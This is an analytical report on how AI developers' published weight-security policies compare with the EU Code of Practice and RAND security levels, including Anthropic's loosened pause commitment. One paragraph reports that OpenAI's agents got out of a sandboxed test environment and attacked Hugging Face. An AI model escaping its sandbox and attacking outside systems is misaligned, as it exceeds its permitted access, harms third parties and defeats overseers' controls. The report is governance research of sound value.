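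| Google | Yes | Partly, through RAND-style levels | None directly | Recommends SL2 to SL4, depending on capability | None recorded |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes, for high-risk models | Most cybercrime groups; insiders | None | Outside red teams "where appropriate" |
| Amazon | Yes | No | None | None | None recorded |
| xAI | Yes | Yes, in one sentence | A "motivated non-state actor" | None | None recorded |
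| Mistral | Yes | No policy among METR's twelve | – | – | – |
| Meta | No | No | None | None | None recorded |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No framework found | – | – | – |

None of these companies claims to have reached a particular RAND level. A blank in the table does not prove a breach, because signatories need not publish their Security Goal. OpenAI, for example, could have a precise goal in its confidential documents.

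Google's published levels are harder to reconcile with the Code. Version 3.0 of its policy, from September 2025, recommends security in line with RAND's SL2 for models that cross its first thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. The Code's minimum includes protection against a ten-person team, an attacker that belongs to SL3, one level higher. Google's level is a recommendation, and its actual security may well be stronger, but going by the public policy alone, a reader would conclude that Google was planning for a weaker attacker than the one it had promised to withstand.

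Google's policy and the Code also differ in when security requirements begin to apply. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), a comparison of company policies with the Code, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or AI research. Google's recommended security levels for those thresholds therefore did not yet apply to it. Under the Code, a signatory may phase in its measures, but it cannot wait until a dangerous capability appears to set its Security Goal.

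Google also allows itself to apply a lower security level than the one it set, if its security matches what other developers apply to models with similar capabilities. If every company adopted that rule, they could all end up with the security of the least careful developer.

Microsoft comes closest to the Code's minimum. For high-risk models, it promises protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders, and it lists encrypted weights and several layers of defence. xAI published its policy on 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after announcing plans to sign. It also claims protection against non-state attackers but does not explain how it achieves this. The Future of Life Institute's entry for the same document covers filters, safety training and system prompts but omits this one-sentence security claim. xAI also says it guards against distillation, in which a rival trains a model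 on another model's answers. Appendix 4 has no measure against distillation.

Amazon does not specify which attackers it is defending against, but it describes its technology in more detail than most companies do. It encrypts model data with 256-bit keys, keeps those keys in a certified service, and runs its models on hardware that it says has confidential computing properties. Two of these protections correspond to the most demanding measures in Appendix 4.2. Amazon presents them as existing features of the cloud it also sells to other companies, so it had a commercial reason to build them.

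Meta, which refused to sign, dated its policy 14 July 2025, four days after the Commission published the Code. For its most dangerous category of model, Meta would restrict access to a small number of experts and prevent theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The words "commercially practicable" let Meta cite cost as a reason not to prevent theft, which the Code does not allow. Meta's policy is vaguer than Microsoft's, but it includes at least as much detail as Amazon's about which attackers the company expects.

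Some of the most ambitious wording comes from outside the group of large signatories. G42, an Emirati developer, describes security that should resist concerted attempts at theft "with support from state programs". Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, plans to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and eventually for states, basing its measures on RAND's report. Both promises depend on future models becoming dangerous, and neither company has shown that it could keep its promise. Still, companies can clearly promise to resist states without signing the Code.

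### Where OpenAI's documents follow the Code

The Code's influence is easiest to see in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI wrote it as both the public summary of its Framework under the Code and the framework that California's frontier AI law requires. The four headings in its list of security measures repeat titles from Appendix 4 almost word for word, including the awkward "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters". The corresponding clause in the California law refers only to protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, so the headings must come from the Code.

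Under those headings, OpenAI lists encryption in storage and transit, limits on how much data can leave through an interface, screening of employees and contractors, and sandboxes. It also requires several people to approve access to the weights, which goes beyond Appendix 4. It does not mention a registry of devices that hold weights, confidential computing, or security chips for encryption keys. It promises "regular" reviews of access, while the Code specifies at least one every six months. OpenAI calls the list non-exhaustive, so it may have the missing measures in place without listing them.

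Before the Code was published, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 already required access management, layered defences, supply-chain security and audits for the company's high-capability models.

The newer parts concern organisation. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's models in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk there. OpenAI will assess its Framework at least once a year and write a plan to fix any failure to follow it. It will also decide every six months whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. These rules follow the Code closely, and OpenAI would have had little reason to design them this way without it. They do not protect the weights by themselves, but they give people inside the company regular chances to notice neglected controls.

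OpenAI applies the Framework's risk processes to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally". This scope is narrower than the Code's commitment, but the security section covers unreleased weights, so the limit may affect only the risk assessments. The limit is consistent with the argument that the Act does not regulate models that are still being tested.

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could begin imposing fines, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which explains how the company follows the Code. The document refers readers to the governance frameworks and gives no example of a change in how OpenAI protects its weights. Its cybersecurity section is about giving trusted defenders access to OpenAI's models.

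The summer's incidents show that a published control may not work. OpenAI writes that it runs models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning they normally cannot send data out. Its agents still got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Either the default did not apply to that test or it failed, and nobody could have learned this from the published summary.

### Why did Anthropic loosen its promise?

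Anthropic changed its commitments on weight security twice, once shortly before the Code and once after signing it. In May 2025 it removed "sophisticated insiders" and insiders working under state pressure from the attackers that its ASL-3 standard had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, and it still covered ordinary employees after the change. But the Code's definition of insiders includes senior managers and industrial spies, some of whom would surely count as sophisticated. Anthropic would therefore have needed a broader security goal than the one in its own policy to meet the Code.

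The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic had earlier promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The old policy also provided for deleting a model's weights if Anthropic could not secure them any other way.

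In July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4, which should stop most state-sponsored groups. It promises that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3, but says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

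Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its protections while others did not, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. It promises to follow the recommendations where it can be confident its competitors are doing the same.

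The argument has some force for theft. Suppose two companies hold equally capable models, and one spends heavily to reach SL4 while the other stays at SL2. A foreign intelligence service that wants such a model will steal the second one, so the first company's spending barely reduces the danger to the public. For a similar reason, the Code exempts models that are less capable than one anybody can download.

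The argument fails when the careful company has the best model, because a thief cannot get an equally good one elsewhere. Anthropic is often at or near the front. Under the Code, signatories must also judge whether the risks from their own models are acceptable, and a competitor's weak security does not make a theft from Anthropic safer. The Signatory Taskforce discussed this problem in the same month as version 3.4, so the Office is at least aware of it.

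Since the rewrite, Anthropic also publishes risk reports, opens some of them to outside review and sets public security goals. It grades its progress towards these goals but does not treat them as firm commitments. By April 2026 it had started the ambitious security research projects included in the goals. Outsiders can now learn more about what Anthropic is doing, but they can no longer hold it to a promise to stop.

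Loosening this policy did not by itself breach the Code. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and deals with legal requirements in separate documents, so its Security Goal under the Code may not have changed. If it did change, the AI Office should have received the new version.

### Why is cause hard to establish?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, whereas the Code asks for public summaries only in some cases. The California law therefore probably did more than the Code to get companies to publish their frameworks in 2026, even where the Code shaped what they wrote.

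Companies can also use one document to satisfy both the Code and the California law. In November 2025 METR revised its template so that a single framework could aim to meet both, and marked which passages came from which, but companies do not mark their own frameworks this way. Anthropic wrote that much of its framework for California "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years". If so, the Code and the California law would account for only a small part of it.

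Security would also have improved for reasons unconnected with either law. Models became more capable, which triggered protections that companies had promised earlier, as with Claude Opus 4. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced emergency safeguards and held back its largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Abdullahi wrote in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that the bigger test would be whether OpenAI made those safeguards permanent. OpenAI acted in August 2026, just after the AI Office gained its powers, so the timing alone cannot separate the incident's effect from the law's.

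Refusers ought to help, because they show what happens without a signature. Suppose researchers could score companies against the 25 objectives in Appendix 4. A signatory meets 14 of them in early 2025 and 20 in late 2026, while a refuser goes from 10 to 14. The signatory has gained six, but the refuser gained four without signing, so the estimated effect of signing is

(20 − 14) − (14 − 10) = 2 objectives.

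Even that figure would be unreliable. The company that refused to sign has the same legal duty under Article 55, and it may have used the Code to work out what "adequate" means. If so, the Code helped both companies and the comparison understates its effect. Companies with good security may also have been more willing to sign, which would explain why the signatory started four objectives ahead and perhaps why it improved faster.

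Too few developers refused to sign the Code for a comparison with those that signed. Meta was the only large Western developer to reject the whole Code, and it would have needed better security regardless of the law once it stopped publishing the weights of its strongest model. The Future of Life Institute found no public framework for DeepSeek or Alibaba, so there is no baseline for measuring change.

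### Before and after fines

Every company policy in the table predates 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and OpenAI had published its summary by the end of July. The table therefore shows only how companies presented their security while the Code carried little risk of punishment, so it cannot be used to judge whether the prospect of a fine changed anything.

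The year before that date is also a poor test of compliance. Because the Commission gave companies leeway on unfinished measures, a company that lacked confidential computing in December 2025 was not necessarily breaking its commitments. The same gap in December 2026 would be harder to excuse, but the public would probably not know about it.

To tell whether security has changed, outsiders would need to know about companies' lapses as well as their promises. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and published four shortcomings, such as finishing a round of model tests three days late. All four concerned model testing rather than weight security. The yearly review under the Code could reveal such lapses, but signatories don't have to publish it.

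The AI Office can make a better comparison from the Model Reports, which include companies' security plans for their next models. If a company wrote in autumn 2025 that it would introduce confidential computing for its next model, the Office could look for it in the next report and ask for proof if it was missing. A series of reports from before and after August 2026 would show whether companies kept their plans more often once they could be fined. To separate the Code's effect from that of California's law or the summer's incidents, the Office would also have to ask each company why it had made the change.
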